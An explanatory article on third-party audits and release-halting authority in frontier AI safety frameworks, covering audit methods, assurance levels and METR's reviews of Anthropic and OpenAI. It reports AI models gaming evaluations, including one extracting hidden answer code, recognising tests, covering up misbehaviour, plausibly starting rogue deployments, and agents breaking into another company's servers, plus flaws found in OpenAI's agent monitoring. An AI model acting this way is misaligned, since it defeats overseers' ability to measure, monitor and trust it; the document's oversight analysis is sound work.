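# Independent audits and the authority to halt releases in AI companies' safety frameworks

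## What safety frameworks promise, and the two parts often missing

A safety framework is a set of rules that an AI company publishes for its own most capable models. The company names the severe harms that concern it, describes how it will test for them, and commits to adding safeguards or holding a model back if the results are bad. The companies that publish these frameworks are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that also tests AI models.

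When a company writes its own safety rules, runs its own tests and judges its own results, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it keeps its commitments. Two provisions bear on this problem, but published frameworks often leave one or both vague or omit them. One is a third-party audit, in which an outside body uses non-public evidence to check whether the company's safety claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. The other is decision authority, the assigned power to approve, halt or resume a release, a training run or a model's internal use.

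Companies do hold models back on their own judgement. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a halt does not always require the missing parts. It is harder to establish whether they make halts more likely or better timed.

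### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fairly typical. OpenAI tracks three risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Each has two capability thresholds, above which stricter rules apply. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before releasing one. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards during its development as well. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human help, as Help Net Security explained in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

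The company runs evaluations to learn whether a model has crossed a threshold, but these can easily underestimate the model's abilities. A model may refuse a dangerous task that it could perform, or fail because it lacks a tool that a real attacker would have. Testers therefore try to draw out its full ability by removing refusals, adding tools and refining their instructions. METR found a commitment to do this in seven of the twelve frameworks.

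Safeguards include protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and limiting what users can get the model to do. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a release if these safeguards fall short, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR also found some form of accountability at all twelve, but the category is broad. It counted Cohere because its chief scientist has the final say over releases, and Google DeepMind because it aims to share information with governments.

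### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea in 2023. The first company piloted such a policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December. "Responsible capability scaling", a plan for managing risk as models grow more capable, was also the first of nine practices in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

A few companies already had safety frameworks when the British and South Korean governments announced, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have joined since. Each signatory promises to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories also commit "not to develop or deploy a model or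 system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

The text is much weaker on the authority to halt releases and on independent audits. Under paragraph VI, companies will develop and review internal accountability frameworks, which includes "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but the paragraph does not require one identifiable person or body to have the power to halt a release. Under paragraph VIII, they will explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could write that outsiders take no part and still satisfy the paragraph. Companies also have a general duty of public transparency, with an exception for information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

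*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised the commitments but marked the paragraph on accountability "Too meta to evaluate". The governments also attached no penalty for breaking the commitments. The British minister Feryal Clark, answering a parliamentary question in July 2025, said that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was talking to the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). There was already some reason for doubt. Four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release, but three of them had not yet given the British institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

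Loose wording has a serious defence. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the frameworks as "if-then commitments" and compared them to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software firm releases to learn from it. He argued that mature research on AI risk could take decades, so companies should try imperfect rules, notice the problems and revise. In his view, critics should watch how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, rather than complain of a lack of rigour. This seems right about thresholds and tests, where the science is immature. It is a weaker excuse for not saying who decides, since a company can name a decision-maker without any science.

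### Testing a model and checking a company

Outsiders can test a company's models for years without anyone checking the company itself. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as attackers, look for failures that nobody listed in advance, and chain small weaknesses together. Staff or outsiders can do either, and both methods examine the model and its safeguards.

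*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines a compliance review as an independent outsider's assessment of whether a company follows its own framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had committed to commissioning such reviews. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. The distinction matters because a company with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance review.

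"Third-party audit" is a broader term than "compliance review". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it to include both verifying a company's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An audit against the company's own framework is a compliance review, but the standard could also be a law or industry best practice. Homewood and colleagues prefer to reserve "audit" for more formal checks, often ones that a law requires. An audit's assurance level expresses how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the access, time and methods behind it.

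In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that full auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

Later arrangements go deeper. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Most of the work concerns how models behave and the systems that monitor them. Transluce's work comes closer to checking the company, because it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which assess whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But none of the assignments ITPro describes checks whether OpenAI follows its framework when it decides on a release.

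### Four powers over a release

Saying that a safety team "can stop a launch" may mean several things. The team may only have the power to make a recommendation that someone else must consider. At Microsoft, for example, executive officers receive a recommendation on each frontier model and make the final decision.

Much depends on what happens when the person with authority over a release does nothing. If a launch needs that person's signature, it can't proceed without it, but if a launch goes ahead unless they object, their inaction allows it. Two companies could therefore give this authority to the same officer role in their frameworks and get opposite results when the officer is absent.

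A body that can overrule a decision sits above the person who makes it. OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay releases over safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. That power is of little use if the committee learns of a case after the launch, so it depends on an escalation rule that sets which findings must go to whom, and by when. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group, which allows review but does not require it.

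The power to let work resume gets the least attention, although whoever ends a pause effectively decides how safe is safe enough. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 and, as Beaumont reported, promised to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", wording that doesn't specify who has to be confident.

### From evidence to action

Between a published promise and a delayed launch there are several steps, and the process can fail at any of them:

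1. **Claim.** The company states publicly what it will do, for instance that it will not release a model above a certain cyber threshold without extra safeguards.
2. **Test.** Staff or outsiders measure whether the model has crossed the threshold.
3. **Report.** Someone writes down the result, with its uncertainties.
4. **Escalation.** The report reaches a person with the power to act.
5. **Decision.** That person approves, delays or restricts the release.
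6. **Consequence.** Engineers and managers carry out the decision, and somebody later determines whether the conditions for going ahead exist.

An invented example shows where an auditor and a named decision-maker have a role. A company called Larkspur plans to release a model on 15 March. Its framework sets a cyber threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Its testers treat success in five of twenty simulated break-ins as the sign that a model has reached that threshold. On 1 March the model succeeds in three. A tester then gives it better tools and more time, and it succeeds in six.

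This ambiguity can arise in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber level, though preliminary tests had not shown that it had.

Suppose first that Larkspur has no auditor and no named decision-maker. The tester sends a memo to her manager, who raises it at the weekly launch meeting. Somebody points out, not unreasonably, that three is below five and that customers will not have the better tools. Those at the meeting ask for another run under the standard conditions, which takes nine days and produces four successes. Nobody decides whether to halt the launch, because nobody is required to. The model goes out on 15 March with a published statement that it scored four out of twenty, below the threshold. The statement describes that run accurately but omits the score of six.

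No one at Larkspur needs to have acted in bad faith for this to happen. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. A worried head of research might have gone to the chief executive on 2 March, and the chief executive might have moved the date that afternoon, but Larkspur's rules did not make this any more likely.

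In a second version of this example, the same company has an auditor with access to its test plans and logs, and a release officer who must sign off on every launch. The company must report any run with five or more successes to both of them within a day. A board committee can overrule the officer. After a halt, only she can let the launch proceed, and she needs a new test report to do so.

The claim is the same as before, but the test may differ because the auditor can object in February that the plan leaves out tools attackers have. The auditor also holds the logs, so no one can quietly omit the six from the report. Escalation takes a day, and on 2 March the officer has to make a decision and put her name to it. She might delay the launch for three weeks while engineers add monitoring and block certain requests, then ask for a new test before she signs.

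She might also sign immediately because she thinks the better tools are unrealistic. The auditor then reports that Larkspur's framework called for testing with such tools and that the release violated the framework. The public gets the same model on the same day as in the first version, but with much more information about it.

Larkspur would have different weaknesses if it had only one of the two parts. An auditor with no decision-maker to report to might find the six and publish the finding in May. Homewood and colleagues list three possible responses to a finding of noncompliance: the company could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Their "minimalist" review uses the first, so a company could commission a genuine review that had no effect on any launch. If a release officer has no auditor and the memo that reaches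 her mentions only the three, she will make a sensible decision based on bad information.

### What the evidence has to answer

The question is whether lacking an auditor or a named decision-maker changes what a company does, or only what outsiders can know about it. A halt at a company with neither shows that a company can stop a release without them, and a reckless release at a company with both would show that they can fail. But single cases like these don't show how often having them would change the outcome of a dangerous launch. Estimating that requires comparing companies, industries, or one company before and after it changed its rules.

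Ordinary testing already leads developers to fix some problems. Brundage and colleagues cite problems that the British and American government institutes found before release and that developers then fixed. But those developers were willing to fix them, and it is harder when a company would rather not act on a finding.

An audit can also affect what a company does, as well as what people know about it. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, so expecting one might change how staff run a test before the auditor reads any logs. They also warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security, which might lead a hesitant release officer to sign off. An auditor's published findings can also matter later if customers, insurers or regulators act on them. Brundage and colleagues say this requires meaningful standards to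 audit against and strong incentives to comply with them.

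## How a third-party audit works, step by step

An audit of an AI company begins with a negotiation over what the auditor may look at. The auditor then turns the company's promises into checkable statements, obtains records, gathers evidence, shows the company a draft and reaches a conclusion. The audit ends with a report, which most readers will see only in shortened form. There is no settled rulebook yet. The fullest accounts are proposals by Homewood and colleagues, who cover compliance reviews, and Brundage and colleagues, who cover audits in general. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much of this work an outsider has been able to do so far.

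### Agreeing the scope

The company brings its framework, public claims and budget to the negotiation, and the auditor brings a view of which risks matter. They should agree on a contract that names the models, risks, decisions and period the auditor will examine. For a compliance review, Homewood and colleagues list six questions to settle and suggest three answers to each, from least to most ambitious. The "Big Four" in their answers are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

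| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
| What can they see? | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | The same, plus internal reports, process records and staff interviews | All of these, plus working messages, system logs and the models |
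| What do they check against? | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of specific controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result to the public, a summary to key stakeholders | A summary to the public, detailed results to key stakeholders |
| What happens after a bad finding? | No delay to any action | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, with a broader set of key areas |
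| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company can combine options from different columns, within limits. For example, it gains little by hiring AI specialists to read organisation charts. Even the comprehensive column does not include delaying actions until the company complies everywhere.

The last row probably matters most in determining whether an audit can affect a release. A yearly review will come months after many launches. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by events such as a planned release, when a finding could still change the decision. They expect companies to resist these reviews because they could delay the launch.

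A scope can also be too narrow in a way that readers won't notice. They may then mistake a sound finding about one part for a finding about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Suppose an auditor spends six weeks on a company's public chatbot and correctly reports that its safeguards block requests for help with cyberattacks. Meanwhile, the company's engineers use a stronger, unreleased model that has no such safeguards and has permission to change the company's own code. A reader who concludes from the accurate report that the company has its cyber risk under control would be wrong.

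Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to focus mainly on the company as a whole, including models that only its staff use, and to be free to widen the scope as problems emerge. This costs more, and a company has understandable reasons to refuse an open-ended search through its systems. If it does, the auditor can at least list what she left out and why.

### Fixing the criteria

Next, the auditor turns the framework, any applicable law and any existing industry standards into a list of statements precise enough that the company could fail to meet them. For each statement, she lists the evidence that would count for or against it.

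Homewood and colleagues recommend doing this with controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that change a risk. In their mock example, the objective is that a safety case should remain accurate after the company deploys the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The objective is hard to check directly, so they break it into controls such as naming two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threat model every quarter and holding a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records whether each one exists in practice.

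This step often fails because the framework's commitments are too vague for the auditor to check. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Because of the word "may," Anthropic complies whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditions that would trigger a consultation, and asking reviewers to list every commitment that needs more precise wording.

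When controls are very rigid, staff can satisfy the list and stop thinking about the risk. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and methods, but to write them down before they see any results. At the invented company Larkspur, the auditor should decide in February which tools count, because by March everyone will know which answer would delay the launch.

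### Getting access

The criteria determine what the auditor has to ask for. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources into four tiers:

- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural sources, such as approval emails, request tickets and internal reports, show whether the intended processes exist.
- Operational sources show how those processes work from day to day. They include staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows one task from start to finish.
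- Technical sources include system logs, test results and the models themselves.

The lower tiers of this list generally support firmer conclusions, but they also expose more of the company's secrets, which companies have some reason to worry about. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later exploited it to reach Capital One's banking data. AI companies could borrow precautions from other industries. An auditor can read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, work on a monitored device, or limit some material to a few members of her team.

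Access can also come too late to be useful. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

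If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the gap against the company, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do better by refusing access than by granting it.

### Gathering the evidence

Auditors rely on documents, logs, interviews and repeated tests, each of which can mislead. Policy documents describe what should happen, which may differ from what does, and logs contain only what somebody set the system to record. Employees may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation, because their pay depends on the company's success, or because they aren't sure what their confidentiality agreements allow. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. Auditors guard against these problems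 mainly by comparing sources that would be hard to falsify together.

Repeating a company's tests is the most technical part. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes three ways to confirm a company's work:

- **Replication.** Assessors run the same tests again with the same prompts and scoring, usually concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. They may find a bug in the original test, or discover that a slight change of wording alters the score. They need a nearly identical version of the model and detailed records of the original procedure, and even then the model's answers will vary between runs.
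- **Methodology review.** Assessors examine whether a test measures the right thing. A hacking exercise might measure skill at attacking real systems, or it might mostly measure skill at puzzles. This kind of review can't catch an error in how somebody ran the test.
- **Holistic review.** Assessors follow the argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

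The Frontier Model Forum separates these from work in which outsiders apply their own methods or supply expertise the company lacks. All of this work can improve the evidence about a model. But the Forum's report explicitly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance, and an assessor could complete every exercise it describes without learning who approved a release or what that person knew at the time.

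### Testing how a company decides

To check decision-making, an auditor has to reconstruct particular decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest using release checklists, escalation logs, decision records and interviews with staff across the company.

Suppose an auditor visits Larkspur in April to examine the 15 March launch. We use the version of the example in which Larkspur has a release officer and a one-day deadline for reporting any run with five or more successes.

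The auditor can begin with the release checklist and work backwards. She looks for the officer's signature, the time the officer signed and the test report the officer relied on. If the signature is older than the report, the approval came before the evidence. If the report omits the run with six successes, the auditor needs to find out where that result was lost.

She should then work forwards from the raw test logs. She picks out every run with five or more successes and looks for a matching entry in the escalation log, with a time and a recipient. This catches inconvenient results that the company lost before they reached the approval paperwork. The checklist can't catch them, because the paperwork for each approval may be tidy without them.

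Interviews help to explain the gaps. The auditor might separately ask the tester, her manager and the officer what happened on 1 March, who could have stopped the launch, and when somebody last stopped one. The tester might say that her team usually repeats a worrying run under standard conditions before logging anything. In that case the escalation log will look clean every month, which is a more serious problem than one missing entry. The auditor can also ask the officer what result would have led her to refuse to sign. If the officer has no answer, her signature may be a formality.

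At the end, the auditor can say whether the right person made the decision at the right time and had the required evidence. She can't tell from these records whether the officer read that evidence carefully. Whether the decision was wise is a question for a review of the framework's adequacy.

### How many records are enough

A large company will have more test runs, tickets and approvals than an auditor can read, so she takes a sample. Suppose 2% of the records show a fault, such as an approval without a test report. If she draws 50 records at random, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one fault. With 150 records, that chance rises to about 95%.

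By the same calculation, if the auditor reads 150 random records and finds no fault, she can be about 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 2%. That is reassuring for routine paperwork but less so for releases, where a single bad decision may be the one that matters. She would do better to read the file on every major release and sample only from the thousands of smaller records.

The arithmetic also assumes that every decision was recorded and that every record was equally likely to be selected. It fails if the company picks the sample, and fails worse if some decisions were never logged. Suppose a company made 1,020 decisions in a year. Staff logged 1,000 of them properly and settled the other 20 in conversation, against the rules and without a record. About 2% of the decisions were faulty, as before, but an auditor who read all 1,000 records would find none of the faults. If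 staff had logged 10 of the 20 faulty decisions, about 1% of the records would show a fault, and a sample of 50 would catch one about 40% of the time.

To detect missing records, the auditor needs a source that would reveal them, such as a confidential channel for employees, because a larger sample won't. Brundage and colleagues also propose accounting for a company's use of computing power, so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as unexplained consumption. They admit that completeness is very hard to establish, since someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

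AI systems may themselves make the logs less reliable. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools that log their systems' actions as security-critical.

### Correcting errors and reaching a conclusion

Before the auditor finishes, the company sees a draft. It can correct factual errors and supply context she missed, since an outsider will sometimes misread an internal system. But the company could also use this review to bargain over her conclusions or delay them until they no longer matter. Brundage and colleagues propose allowing comments only at defined points, keeping a record of the company's objections and the auditor's replies, and sending unresolved disputes to something like arbitration.

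The auditor then compares her evidence with the criteria and states a conclusion and how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express that confidence. "Black-box" access lets the auditor put inputs into a model and read its outputs, "white-box" access lets her fully examine its internal workings, and "gray-box" access falls in between. The readiness estimates date from January 2026.

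| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can detect, and what it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions, with safeguards on or off; written statements from the company; some internal information about the system | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Detects dangers that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between policy and documents. Can miss gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
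| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; decision records; staff across several functions | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the tested model is the deployed one; review of checklists and escalation logs | Detects negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. Can miss problems outside the sample, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
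| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Detects most concealment and corner-cutting, and undisclosed major training runs. Can miss very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
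| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; weights, training data and physical sites | Hardware verification; several independent teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Detects deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs. Can miss wholly new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The level describes the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that audits cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels.

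They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They acknowledge that audits at these two levels can find honest mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to uncover fraud, which is a problem for anyone who wants audits because they distrust the companies.

### Reporting

The finished report should state the audit's scope and exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any recommendations. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

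Even if an audit is good, the company may remove a passage from the report that readers need to judge the conclusion, or readers may take "we found no evidence of X" to mean that X is absent. Financial auditors have long struggled with the second problem, because much of the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is more than auditors promise.

### A real example at the lowest level

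In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It defined sabotage risk as the risk that the company's models would act autonomously, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible" for Anthropic's deployed models. METR published an accompanying external assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits.

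The review took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests.

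Anthropic first said that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. The amount of pressure mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning reliably on complex tasks, and a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave things out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

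METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. It listed nine minor and three significant disagreements but thought none of them would overturn that conclusion. An earlier draft had contained 17 minor and six significant disagreements, many of which Anthropic addressed by changing its report. METR still objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR thought current systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage if a company took no precautions.

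Much remained unchecked. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, a sensible way to catch misstatements, but had managed to interview only one by the time of writing. It noticed no substantial inconsistency. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Those estimates supported the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable. METR also could not publish the checklist answers, so readers have to trust its judgement of them.

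METR assessed a written argument about risk for models that were already in use, and no launch depended on the result. The review did not assess compliance, and an auditor checking Anthropic's release decisions would have needed quite different records.

Later reviews followed a similar pattern. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received five passages omitted from the public version and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and promised to update its review if the public text changed in ways that materially affected its opinion (METR, 2026). In May, it made the same promise about its review of Anthropic's argument on automated AI research (METR, 2026).

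### What the tests cannot settle

Those promises concern changes to a document, but the systems change much more often. A company can give a model a new tool, relax a filter or route some users to a different version, and any of these may invalidate an earlier audit's findings. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's certification state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

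A more troubling problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. In its 2025 review, METR thought that Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could exclude this. METR argued that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests during training without reasoning about it in words. By 2026 the concern had spread. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that developers were losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. NPR also reported a more hopeful view from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI. He thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks to pursue very long-term goals.

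Cheating by the model can undermine even an apparently simple measurement. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

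The result depended on how METR treated those attempts. Under its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discarded the attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. If it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. The highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest, and METR did not regard any of them as robust.

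METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but because the independent measurement had failed, METR relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Checking conduct when safety is uncertain

An auditor can often establish what a company did even when nobody can establish that its model is safe. For example, she can find out whether staff gave both the 11-hour and 270-hour estimates to the person who approved the release, without knowing which estimate is better. She can also check whether the company ran the tests it promised, reported the bad runs along with the good ones, and waited for the required approval before launch. Brundage and colleagues give a similar example of what an AAL-2 audit could deliver, in which the auditor reproduced the company's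 capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its release gate.

I think this reply is largely right, but its value depends on what the framework requires.

If a safety framework forbids releasing a model above a threshold that nobody can measure, a company can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. The framework can reduce this problem by stating what staff must do when the evidence is inconclusive, such as treat the threshold as crossed. An auditor can check whether staff followed that rule much more easily than whether the model crossed the threshold.

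Evidence about conduct may also become a larger part of the evidence about safety. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and OpenAI had shared the incidents. If a later model misbehaves much less, training may have improved it, or it may have learned to evade the monitoring. METR argues that pre-release tests cannot distinguish between these two cases, and that an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems. In a progress report that same month, METR (2026) said that for risks of this kind, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release.

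## What outside evaluators could see and publish in 2026

Until 2026, an outside evaluator often saw little more than a nearly finished model, shortly before its release. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. Over the next year, several developers let outsiders see more of the company. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff.

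Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues for this change in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A model that staff use internally can do harm long before release, for example by interfering with its successor's training. Like METR, Apollo concludes that evaluators need access to the company's internal systems as well as to the model.

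### Four companies share their internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how its staff used and monitored them.

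METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. METR now lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit some reports for approval. But each company could still redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without notice to readers.

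A company could also withdraw without an announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth developer had joined, seen a damning private report and withdrawn, the public report would still have covered the same four companies, and readers could not have known that the worst case was missing. There is no evidence that this happened, but the terms allowed it, so the public report can't show how the industry as a whole was doing.

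METR says it accepted this because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this dependence affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgements. It rarely pushed back on redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

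METR has published criticism despite its dependence on goodwill. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

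### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to stress-test the system that monitors its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

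The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards for its internal agents. OpenAI said it had since patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The researchers examined the system as it was up to and including 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the researchers had finished. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and METR and Redwood couldn't disclose those redactions independently.

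Although the evaluators now worked inside the company, these terms were in one way worse for the public than METR's terms in the spring, which at least let METR tell readers when a serious gap affected its conclusions. An evaluator with deep access and weak publication rights may help a company fix its systems, as OpenAI says this pilot did, without giving outsiders much reason to trust them. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

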